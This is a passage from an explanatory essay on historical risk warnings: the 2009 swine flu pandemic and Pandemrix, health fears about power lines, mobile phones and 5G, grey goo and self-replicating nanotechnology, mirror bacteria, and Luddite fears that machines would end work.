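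An international committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 campaign, reviewed WHO's response and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration. It said that WHO's formal definition of a pandemic depended on how far a virus spread, not how many people it killed, and that the deleted phrase had never been part of that definition. But it criticised WHO for using the inconsistent description, for keeping the membership of its emergency committee secret and for failing to disclose advisers' interests properly.

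A review cannot prove that money influenced nobody's judgement, but the timing of the declaration is some evidence against the accusation. Several governments had pressed WHO in May not to move to the highest alert, and Chan waited until the virus's spread was beyond reasonable dispute. An organisation trying to trigger vaccine sales would have had good reason to declare a pandemic sooner.

### How many people died in 2009

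The count of 18,500 confirmed deaths understated the toll, because most people who die of flu are never given a laboratory test, especially in poor countries. Fatimah Dawood and her colleagues (2012) estimated the toll by combining infection rates with the share of infected patients who died, and adjusting for the higher risk of death in poorer regions. Their central estimate for the first year was 284,500 deaths from respiratory and heart disease, with a range of about 152,000 to 575,000. Just over half of the estimated deaths were in Africa and South-East Asia, where little direct evidence was available.

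Lone Simonsen and her colleagues (2013) used death records from about 20 countries to estimate excess deaths, then extended the results to the rest of the world. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 excess respiratory deaths worldwide in the last nine months of 2009. In both studies, the estimated toll was many times the confirmed figure and varied greatly by region. Simonsen's team calculated far higher death rates in parts of Latin America than in Europe.

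The pandemic killed about as many people as an ordinary flu season, as the critics had said. But seasonal flu mostly kills the elderly, while Dawood's team estimated that 80 per cent of those who died in 2009 were under 65. Many older people had some immunity from related viruses they had caught when young. The team estimated that nearly 10 million years of life were lost, more than three times as many as if the same number of deaths had followed the age pattern of seasonal flu. The pandemic could reasonably have seemed mild to a European, but the warning of a dangerous new virus was right for many younger people and for some other parts of the world.

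The worst predictions for swine flu were far too high. In July 2009 British officials published a planning scenario with up to 65,000 deaths, and the country recorded 457. The officials had described the figure as a reasonable worst case, not a forecast, but few headlines included that qualification. Vaccination explains little of the difference because most doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

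### Orders that governments could not cancel

Governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be. Early data from Mexico suggested that about 4 infected people in 1,000 were dying, but the rate turned out to be many times lower. Manufacturers had limited capacity, so a country that waited risked getting nothing until the danger had passed. France ordered 94 million doses and used about 6 million. Part of the surplus arose because officials had expected everyone to need two doses, but trials showed in September that one was enough for most adults.

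An order like that can be a good decision even if most of the vaccine is wasted, as long as officials judged the odds sensibly from the evidence they had. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response in 2010, called the response proportionate and effective on those grounds. She also drew attention to an avoidable mistake. Britain's contract with Baxter let it cancel part of its order, but its contract with the larger supplier, GlaxoSmithKline, did not, so it had to negotiate its way out of the surplus.

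WHO's alert system made this problem worse because some countries had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect when it declared a pandemic. The declaration meant that the virus had spread widely, but governments also needed to know how dangerous it was before deciding how much vaccine to buy. The contracts tied the two judgements together, much as Sencer's memo had in 1976. A contract with a cancellation clause costs more or may put the buyer further back in the queue, but it lets a government secure vaccine early and reduce the order as evidence comes in.

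### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

The most serious side effect of the 2009 campaign came from Pandemrix, a GlaxoSmithKline vaccine that about 30 million Europeans received. In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden sleep and, often, sudden loss of muscle control. Finnish researchers found that people aged 4 to 19 were about 13 times as likely to develop it if they had been vaccinated, with about one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated. In England, Elizabeth Miller and her colleagues estimated about one case per 55,000 doses in children. Nearly all the patients carried a particular version of an immune-system gene.

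Doctors in England recorded 70 deaths from the pandemic virus among children, or about 6 per million, while the estimated narcolepsy risk for a vaccinated English child was about 18 per million. However, narcolepsy is rarely fatal, and most of the children who died already had other illnesses. Vaccination therefore still seems to have been a good choice for children with serious conditions, but in hindsight a healthy child might have been better off with a different vaccine.

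Officials could not have made that comparison in 2009. The trials had included far too few children to detect a risk of one in 16,000, and narcolepsy often takes months to diagnose. Vaccinating the people at highest risk first, as Britain did, limits how many people are exposed to an unknown side effect while doctors watch for it. But the first warnings about Pandemrix came long after most of the vaccinations. A staged campaign would have prevented many of these cases only if governments had waited until the pandemic was over to vaccinate healthy children.

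## Health fears about power lines, mobile phones and 5G

Since 1979, some researchers have warned that power lines may give children leukaemia. Later warnings were about brain tumours from mobile phones and illness from the masts of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Few people gave up electricity or phones in response. The phone warning is unusually easy to test because almost everyone went on to use a mobile phone.

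### Why the type of radiation matters

X-rays, light and radio waves all deliver energy in packets called photons, and the higher the frequency, the more energy each photon carries. X-rays are ionising, which means a single photon can knock an electron out of an atom and damage DNA. A phone's photons carry roughly a million times too little energy to do this. A stronger signal contains more photons, but each carries the same energy. Non-ionising radiation can still be harmful. Ultraviolet light, for example, can alter DNA and cause skin cancer, but each of its photons has several hundred thousand times the energy of one from a phone.

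Strong radio waves heat the body, and international limits keep that heating small. Below those limits, radio waves have no established way to cause cancer, according to *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization’s programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026).

Power lines carry current that alternates only 50 or 60 times a second and creates a magnetic field that passes through walls. Very strong fields at these frequencies can stimulate nerves, but the international guideline limit for public exposure is 200 microtesla, and most homes have less than 0.1.

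### Power lines and childhood leukaemia

In 1979 the epidemiologist Nancy Wertheimer and the physicist Ed Leeper reported that Denver children who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near wiring that carried heavy currents. They estimated exposure from the type of wires outside each home and their distance from it, without measuring any magnetic fields. Ten years later Paul Brodeur's articles in the *New Yorker* brought the fear to a wide audience.

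Martha Linet and her colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute tested the idea more directly by measuring fields in children's homes for 24 hours. In 1997 they reported little evidence that children with leukaemia had been exposed to stronger fields than other children, and no link with the type of wiring. But very few homes had strong fields, so a single study could provide little evidence about their effects.

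Ahlbom, Day and colleagues (2000), in *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, combined the individual records of nine studies, including Linet's, to get a larger sample of 3,247 children with leukaemia and 10,400 without. More than 99 per cent of the children were exposed to less than 0.4 microtesla, and the researchers found no clear increase in risk at those levels. Above 0.4 microtesla, the risk was twice as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 3.13). A second pooled analysis that year, covering twelve studies, found a similar increase above 0.3 microtesla, according to *A precautionary public health protection strategy*.

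A result like that is unlikely to be due to chance, but selection bias could plausibly explain it. In five of Ahlbom's nine studies, researchers needed families' cooperation to measure fields inside their homes. Parents of a sick child usually agree to take part. Among families with healthy children, poorer ones tend to refuse more often, and they may also be more likely to live near power lines. If so, the comparison group would contain too few highly exposed children.

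The absence of a few families from the comparison group could explain the whole effect. In those five studies, 36 of the 2,201 children with leukaemia lived in the strongest fields, compared with 25 of the 3,547 healthy children. The proportions would have been equal if 33 more of the healthy children, less than 1 per cent of that group, had lived in fields that strong. However, highly exposed families would have to have been less than half as likely as others to take part, which is a strong bias.

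The four Nordic studies provide a partial check, because researchers calculated the fields from power line records and did not need to enter homes. These studies also found about twice the risk, but they included only eight highly exposed children with leukaemia, so the result could easily be due to chance.

Another possibility is confounding, in which some other feature of homes near power lines causes the disease. Ahlbom and colleagues adjusted for social class, traffic fumes, type of housing and how often families moved, and the result barely changed. But scientists don't know what causes most childhood leukaemia, so they cannot be sure they have adjusted for the right factors.

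British data suggest that something other than magnetic fields is involved. Researchers had found slightly more leukaemia among children born within 600 metres of high-voltage lines. In *Childhood cancer and magnetic fields from high-voltage power lines*, none of the fields calculated for homes more than 200 metres away reached 0.1 microtesla, and the researchers concluded that magnetic fields were extremely unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In 2014 Kathryn Bunch and her colleagues reported that the extra risk near the lines had disappeared among children born since the 1980s, although the lines were still there.

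The link between magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia has weakened in pooled analyses but has not disappeared. *Pooled analysis of recent studies on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, which covered seven studies published after 2000, put the risk at 1.44 times normal in the strongest fields, with a range of 0.88 to 2.36. *Exposure to extremely low-frequency magnetic fields and childhood cancer*, a 2021 analysis of 27 studies, gave 1.72 at 0.4 microtesla, but it included many of the older studies and shares their weaknesses.

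The leukaemia warning is therefore still unresolved, although the possible harm is small. If strong fields double the risk and 0.8 per cent of children live in them, they cause fewer than one in a hundred cases of childhood leukaemia, which is too few to detect in national cancer statistics.

### Brain tumours and unreliable memories

A phone exposes the head most during a call, so researchers have concentrated on tumours there, especially glioma, the most common malignant brain tumour. Interphone, the largest study of its kind, covered 13 countries and compared the past phone use reported by 5,190 people with brain tumours and 7,658 people without them.

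In the results, published in 2010, regular phone users were about 19 per cent less likely to have glioma than other people. But the risk was about 40 per cent higher among the heaviest users, who reported at least 1,640 hours of calls, equivalent to half an hour a day for nine years. Phones are unlikely to protect against cancer, so the lower risk among regular users suggests bias. Healthy people who didn't use a phone were less interested in joining a phone study, which left too many phone users in the comparison group.

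Interphone's earlier results on acoustic neuroma, a benign tumour of the nerve from the ear to the brain, had shown the same pattern. Milham (2006), in *Mobile phone use and risk of glioma in adults*, counted 28 risk estimates below the no-effect value and only five above it. He put the probability of this imbalance arising by chance at less than one in 10,000. That figure is too low because many of the estimates came from the same patients and were not independent, but the imbalance is still suspicious.

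The increase among heavy users may come from faulty memory. Phone company records showed that people in Interphone's top category had used their phones less than a quarter as much as they said. Patients with glioma also tended to overestimate their use in the more distant past, perhaps because they were looking for a cause or because the tumour had affected their memory.

Danish researchers avoided interviews by linking 420,095 phone subscribers to the national cancer register. *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* reports that in 2006 they found no difference in brain tumour rates between subscribers and other people, give or take 10 per cent. But the study could have missed a real effect, because a subscription does not show how much somebody talks and the researchers had to count people with company phones as non-users.

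A later study, COSMOS, was designed to avoid these weaknesses. Feychting, Schüz and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, asked 264,574 people in five countries about their phone use before any of them had a diagnosed brain tumour. They corrected the answers with phone company records and followed people for about seven years. There were 149 gliomas, and the risk did not rise with hours of use. The top tenth of users had 1.07 times the risk of light users, with an uncertainty range of 0.62 to 1.86, so COSMOS alone cannot exclude the increase Interphone reported. Combining COSMOS with two earlier studies that also followed people over time gave a relative risk of 0.94 (0.84 to 1.04) for people who had used phones for at least ten years.

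### Tumours in male rats

The most worrying evidence came from the US government's National Toxicology Program. In 2018 it reported "clear evidence" that phone radiation had caused a rare heart tumour in male rats, and weaker evidence for brain tumours. Five or six of the 90 males in each group given the highest dose developed the heart tumour, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. Females showed no clear effect.

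These rats absorbed up to 6 watts per kilogram over their whole bodies for about nine hours a day. The highest dose was 75 times the international whole-body limit for the public, although a phone held to the ear can expose a small part of the head to much more than that limit. The unexposed males also died younger than the exposed ones, so they had less time to develop tumours.

Japanese and Korean teams then repeated part of the experiment with a shared protocol. To Vima's *Αθώα τα κινητά, δεν προκαλούν καρκίνο* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that they found no significant increase in tumours of the brain, heart or adrenal glands, and no genetic damage. The Japanese team reported no "reproducible" effects on cancer or DNA, according to Microwave News (2026), a newsletter that has long covered the possible risks. The teams used only 4 watts per kilogram and fewer animals, so they did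 not rule out an effect at 6 watts per kilogram. But their results make the American finding less convincing, and tumours that appear only at that higher dose would tell us little about ordinary phone use.

### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

In 2002, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, classified power-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). It added radio waves to the group in 2011. Many people took this as an official finding that phones might well cause cancer.

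IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer at some dose, not how many people it harms. Group 1 contains both tobacco and processed meat, although smoking is far more dangerous. IARC placed DDT in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", which is one level above 2B. An agent can enter Group 2B on "limited" evidence in people, meaning that researchers have seen a link that could credibly be causal but cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding. For radio waves, that evidence came largely from Interphone's heaviest users and a series of Swedish studies. Group 2B also includes agents with even less human evidence, such as three plasticisers that IARC (2026) placed there in June 2026, mainly because of animal and laboratory results.

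IARC had not reassessed radio waves by October 2026. Its advisers recommended a new review in 2019 and again in 2024, when they suggested waiting until late 2027 at the earliest, according to Microwave News's *IARC Again Asked to Review RF Cancer Risk, Just Not Right Away* (2024). The advisers gave power-frequency fields no priority. The meetings IARC has announced up to October 2027 cover cannabis smoke, lead and cadmium.

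The US government has reopened the question of whether mobile phones harm health. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration removed web pages that described phones as safe, according to Erzen's *HHS to Study Cellphone Health Risks, as FDA Scrubs Online Safety Claims*, an article from a campaign group that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once chaired. A spokesman said the pages contained "old conclusions". Opening an inquiry is not evidence of harm, and IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) doubts that this one will add much to existing research.

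### The dispute over the WHO's reviews

The WHO commissioned reviews of the research in 2019. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024) combined 63 articles for the review of cancer in people, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*. They estimated phone users' risk of glioma at 1.01 times that of non-users, with a range of 0.89 to 1.13, and found no increase with years of use or hours of calls. They had "moderate" confidence that phones do not cause brain tumours, the highest rating their method normally gives to observational studies.

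A separate WHO-commissioned review of animal studies concluded with high confidence that radio waves cause heart and brain tumours in male rats. It relied heavily on the American experiment and a similar Italian one, and appeared before the Japanese and Korean results. The Australian radiation regulator, ARPANSA, reports in its *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026) that Germany's radiation protection office has criticised the review for departing from its published plan and for numerous errors. ARPANSA is not neutral, because it employs Karipidis.

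Critics of the human review have emphasised such ties. Karipidis also belongs to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, which writes the exposure limits, so a finding of harm below those limits would count against his own organisation's work. A group of scientists who want stricter limits argued in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) that the reviews "provide no assurance of safety". BERENIS, a Swiss expert group, considered the evidence too weak for firm conclusions in its *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025), but saw hardly any sign of substantial harm to healthy people.

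The critics are right that the reviews do not prove phones safe. Combining 63 articles does not remove a bias that many of them share. Cancer registers avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to take part.

### What brain-tumour rates can rule out

Mobile phones were rare in New Zealand in 1990, as they were in other rich countries. About half the population had one by 2000, and almost everybody did by 2006. Elwood and Karipidis found that the country's rate of glioma among people aged 10 to 69 fell slightly between 1995 and 2020. Researchers in the Nordic countries, Canada and the United States have also found no increase that matches the spread of phones.

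The preparedness paradox can explain very little of this. Some people used headsets, but the alarm did not stop the enormous growth in phone use. Newer networks did expose the head to much less radiation per call, but for technical reasons. The rates are therefore strongest as evidence about the phones of the 1990s, which gave the highest doses and have had the longest time to cause tumours.

If a share *p* of the population has *R* times the normal risk, the overall rate should rise by p × (R − 1).

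| Assumed effect | Share of population | Expected rise in glioma |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the risk, as in Interphone's heaviest users | 5% | 2% |
| 2.5 times the risk | 10% | 15% |
| 1.5 times the risk | 90% | 45% |
| Twice the risk | 90% | 90% |

Three simulation studies cited by Karipidis and colleagues found that if phones raised their users' risk by more than half after ten years or more, the increase would have shown up in national rates. This counts heavily against the Swedish studies, some of which reported larger effects. *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* nevertheless concludes that phone radiation causes glioma. A rise of 45 per cent in national rates would be obvious, but a rise of 2 per cent would be lost in normal variation, so the rates can't show whether Interphone's result for heavy users was real.

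The delay between exposure and disease matters too. If tumours took ten years to appear, the 2020 rates would reflect phone use up to 2010, by which time nearly everyone had a phone. If they took 20 years, the rates would reflect use only up to 2000, when half the population had one. Elwood and Karipidis say that the New Zealand data rule out a 15 per cent increase in users' risk even with a 20-year delay. That seems optimistic, since that increase would have raised the 2020 rate by only about 7.5 per cent, and earlier rates by less. With a 30-year delay, the rates so far would reveal little, although some tumours would probably appear earlier than average, as the first cases of variant CJD did.

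The total could also hide a rise in one kind of tumour. In 2018 Alasdair Philips and his colleagues reported that glioblastoma, the deadliest glioma, had more than doubled in England in 20 years while less aggressive types had declined, and they suspected an environmental cause. Better scans and changes in how doctors classify tumours could produce the same pattern by moving patients from one category to another.

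The warning that phones would cause an epidemic of brain tumours was a false alarm. A small risk to the heaviest users, or one that takes more than 20 years to appear, remains possible, but there is little evidence for either.

### The attacks on 5G masts

5G also uses radio waves, some of them at higher frequencies that penetrate less deeply into the body. A mast is usually much further from people than the phones they hold, so it exposes them to far less radio-wave energy. Karipidis and colleagues found no link between broadcasting or phone masts and childhood leukaemia, but they found no suitable studies of masts and brain tumours in adults.

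In early 2020 a rumour spread online that 5G caused COVID-19 or weakened people's resistance to it. Radio waves cannot create a virus, and the disease also spread in places without 5G. By summer arsonists had set fire to dozens of masts in Britain, and similar attacks had taken place in the Netherlands and elsewhere. People threatened and assaulted telephone engineers, many of whom were not working on 5G. In April arsonists damaged a mast that served Birmingham's emergency COVID-19 hospital, when patients could not receive visitors and depended on phones to speak to their families.

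## Grey goo and the fear of self-replicating nanotechnology

Grey goo is an imagined disaster in which microscopic machines copy themselves out of control and turn living things into more machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Nobody has ever built the machines he warned about.

### Assemblers and replicators

Drexler proposed a new way of making things, which he called nanotechnology. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, the width of a few atoms. Its basic tool would be the assembler, a robot arm about a hundred atoms long that would press reactive molecules into place one after another. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote his design at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Conveyors would bring the molecules, and a reading device would turn the bumps on a tape-like molecule into arm movements. If the assembler system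 could also process raw chemicals, and the tape described every part including the tape itself, the system would be a replicator.

Drexler assumed a replicator made of a billion atoms. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium divides. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one replicator into more than 68 billion.

Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, "at least if we make no preparation". His warning was conditional and had no date. He argued for preparation rather than a halt to research because he thought the technology was inevitable and wanted democratic countries to develop it first.

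### Three hours to consume the living world

Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed estimate of how such a disaster might unfold. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with the fastest growth he thought plausible:

1. The smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and a mass of one gigadalton, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. It might copy itself in 100 seconds.
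2. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon. Replicators made mostly of carbon could therefore reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.
3. That total is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first replicator, which takes about 109 doublings.
4. At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take 10,900 seconds, or about three hours.

The size of the original leak hardly matters, because starting with a million replicators instead of one would save only 20 doublings, or about half an hour.

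### What would slow it down

Three hours assumes that every replicator always has food, energy and somewhere to put its waste heat. Freitas examined each assumption in turn.

Replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres a second from a single site would take about a month to cover the Earth. Somebody who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes, so distance would slow an accidental release much more than an attack.

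Replicators could also run short of sulphur. Existing designs contained up to 8 per cent sulphur, while the human body contains about 0.2 per cent. Waiting for enough of it could slow copying by a factor of 41, stretching three hours to about five days, though a designer might avoid the problem by using less sulphur. The replicators would also be confined mostly to living matter, because ordinary rock contains too little energy to power them.

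Waste heat is the hardest limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. If their last doubling took 100 seconds, the replicators would produce heat thousands of times faster than the Earth receives it from the sun, and their raw material would burn before they could use it. The table gives the shortest time the final doubling could take while keeping the planet below a given temperature.

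| Average warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest final doubling |
|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months |
| 19 °C | 4 months |
| 39 °C | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 92 °C, when water boils | 12 days |

Heat would become a problem long before the replicators had consumed all living things. If warming were held to 19 °C, the first 95 or so doublings would take less than three hours and produce 50 million tonnes of replicators, only 0.001 per cent of the mass of all living things. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

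Replicators therefore could not multiply quickly without being conspicuous, because fast growth would create hot spots that infrared satellites could detect. Freitas estimates that growth slow enough to add only 4 °C would take about 20 months, but his formula suggests nearly twice that once the earlier doublings are included. Very slow replicators might not keep up with plants, which could regrow between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year.

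Freitas concluded that people could detect every version of the disaster early enough to stop it. His figures don't fully support this. If replicators released only a thousandth as much heat, the last doubling could take about 20 minutes without boiling the oceans, although he knew of no design that would release so little. Airborne replicators living on sunlight and carbon dioxide, which he also considered, would block out the sun about three and a half hours after first dimming it by 1 per cent. More sensitive dust monitors might give earlier notice, but his remedy was to drop nets carried by defensive nanorobots from a million sites, and nobody knows how to build those robots either.

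### From a technical book to a royal worry

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that some technologies were too dangerous to pursue, including machines that could copy themselves. The German journalist Frank Schirrmacher wrote on Edge, a website for essays on science, that both Joy and Freitas were discussing a technology so remote that it was too early to say it was even in its infancy.

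Fiction gave the idea a much larger audience. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and infect people, according to University of Toronto Magazine. At about the same time, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology research until the products had passed safety tests. Time reported that the group's work had prompted Prince Charles to plan a meeting on the subject at his country house, and that he feared grey goo. In July 2004 the prince wrote that he had never used the phrase and that such robots belonged in science fiction. He said he was concerned that scientists might overlook more ordinary risks.

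By then governments were spending heavily on a different kind of nanotechnology. The word had come to cover fine particles, thin coatings and small electronic parts, as well as sunscreens and windows that shed dirt, none of which could copy itself.

### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was the best-known scientist to call the idea impossible. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control every atom near a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they carried.

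*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no fingers for gripping individual atoms. They would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours, as they do when enzymes build molecules in living cells. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what chemistry would do the same job without water.

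Drexler answered that mechanical positioning could bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart. Smalley thought this would work for very few reactions, because molecules have to meet along a precise path and a robot arm is too crude to guide them.

Smalley overstated how much enzymes depend on water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with very little water. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse that part of Smalley's case, though Drexler founded the institute, so it was not a neutral source. But Smalley's doubts about the range of reactions were reasonable, and only experiments could settle them. A National Research Council committee that reviewed Drexler's technical work in 2006 took a similar view. It found that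 the performance of such systems could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it recommended experiments.

The dispute also had less to do with grey goo than either side's supporters assumed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Smalley objected to building things with robot arms, not to self-replication. Bacteria already copy themselves using molecular machinery. If Smalley was right, a replicator would have to resemble a living cell, but it might still be dangerous.

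### Factories instead of free-living machines

Drexler had meanwhile changed his design. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described a factory that would join small molecules from a prepared solution into larger and larger parts over ten stages. It would make about a kilogram of product an hour, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A later version would fit on a desk.

In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Drexler explained what this meant for safety. Production could still grow very quickly because a factory could make parts for another factory, but the machines would be unable to move around, feed on natural materials or mutate. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Building a free-living replicator would be much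 harder and less useful, so a manufacturer would have no reason to try.

This is a strong argument that an accident is unlikely, but it does not cover deliberate harm. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could in theory build a dangerous replicator on purpose, and said governments should prohibit building one. They expected conventional weapons made in molecular factories to be a more serious threat, because these would be easier to build and attract more money.

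In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no serious effort to develop them. They rejected a general moratorium but recommended tighter controls on loose nanoparticles.

### Why the disaster never came

Nobody built a replicator or came close, so grey goo did not happen. Scientists have been able to move single atoms since 1989, but they do it with laboratory microscopes that cannot build copies of themselves. Grey goo does not count as an averted disaster, because no government adopted the ETC Group's moratorium and no company abandoned a replicator project in response to the warning.

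The redesign gives engineers a good reason not to build replicators if the technology ever arrives. But it cannot explain why the fear faded, because Drexler had published it eight years before Joy's essay. Denials by prominent scientists probably did more to calm officials, even though Smalley had not proved his case. The public had also been using nanotechnology products for several years without seeing anything like a swarm.

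### False or premature?

A warning is false if the harm would not occur even under the conditions it describes, but only premature if those conditions have not arrived. The fear that the kind of nanotechnology research under way in 2003 would release runaway machines was false, because nobody was working on anything that could replicate out of control. The belief that molecular manufacturing would require free-living replicators was probably false too, since the factory design does not use them. But Drexler's original claim, that a replicator able to live on ordinary biological material could be catastrophic, cannot yet be tested.

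Officials should return to a premature warning if the technology changes, though they can forget a false one. It helps to say in advance what would count as a change. For grey goo, a sensible trigger would be a machine that can build most of its own working parts from materials found in nature. Without a trigger, people can go on calling a warning premature whatever the evidence shows.

Some precautions have so little downside that they are worth taking in the meantime. Freitas proposed an immediate moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage for themselves, while allowing simulations to continue. A moratorium would have done almost no economic harm, because nobody had a commercial use for the machines. His proposal for permanent satellite surveillance would have been much harder to justify.

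### Nanoparticles, a damaged reputation and a bomb

The more immediate concern was the toxicity of particles already on sale. Time reported that the pathologist Vyvyan Howard had reviewed the research for the ETC Group and concluded that ultrafine particles could pass through skin and other tissues and might be toxic in vulnerable parts of the body. Later research gave some support to such concerns. In 2008 scientists found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos, although short or tangled ones did not. A particle's size, shape and chemistry all affect its risk, so this result does not show that sunscreen is harmful.

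Many scientists complained that talk of grey goo, which dominated the headlines, distracted people from these questions. But the talk also helped bring about the Royal Society's inquiry, which focused mostly on realistic risks, including nanoparticles. The scare may have drawn official attention to nanoparticles sooner than a report on their toxicity would have.

The fear of grey goo more clearly harmed Drexler's own research programme. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) writes that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. He says that researchers who made particles and coatings feared that stories about deadly robots would reduce public support for their work, and that the organisers of the federal nanotechnology programme avoided any mention of his ideas. This is one side's account, and sceptics also had scientific reasons for not funding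 him. But the motive he describes was real, since Smalley openly worried that frightening speculation would hurt the field.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the dangers. But he wished he had chosen a less catchy name and started describing desktop factories sooner.

In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group called Individuals Tending toward the Wild claimed responsibility and cited the danger of self-replicating nanomachines. The group opposed modern technology in general and admired the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski, so it might have attacked scientists even if it had never heard of grey goo. Still, the scenario helped it justify targeting nanotechnology researchers.

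### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* about a different kind of replicator, mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

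Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of these defences. The viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it. Adamala and her colleagues feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. A mirror bacterium could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but it could use some that have no left- or right-handed form, and a photosynthetic version could make its own food.

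The warning about mirror bacteria has a firmer basis than the one about grey goo, because bacteria already replicate and chemists have made some mirror-image enzymes. The scientists estimated that a complete mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require major technical advances. Several of them could have helped to build one. Adamala gave up her own work towards a mirror cell, which is good evidence that she was sincere but does not prove that the bacterium would be as dangerous as she fears.

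The group also asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt, but it did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a living mirror cell is a very long way off and that fear of it should not hold back research on the molecules.

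As of October 2026, nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium, and restraint depends mainly on scientists and funders rather than on a binding treaty. If they hold back, nobody will find out how dangerous the organism would have been, but laboratory tests of how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules can provide some evidence without building one.

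## Recurring fears that machines will end work

Labour-saving machines have been common for more than two centuries, and so have warnings about them. People often confuse the warning that machines will cause lasting mass unemployment with the warning that they will ruin particular workers by making their skills worthless. The second can come true without the first, because a country may have plenty of jobs while people who lost their trade never earn as much again.

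### Luddites and handloom weavers

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed knitting frames, cloth-shearing machines and power looms. They were mostly defending their wages and the customs of their trades, not predicting an end to work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

The handloom weavers had good reason to worry. A cotton weaver earned more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 but about 6 by the early 1830s, and prices fell much less than that. Wages started falling before factories had many power looms, because newcomers crowded into an easily learned trade. The looms then made recovery impossible. Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and about 10,000 by 1860. Factories hired many people in the meantime but preferred women and children to middle-aged weavers.

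Workers in general also waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. On his figures, someone could have worked from childhood to old age without seeing much of the gain. Wages grew faster than output over the next 60 years. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, estimate faster wage growth in the early period, so it is uncertain how long workers waited. Machines did ruin particular workers, as some had warned, but mass unemployment did not last.

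### From Keynes to the Triple Revolution

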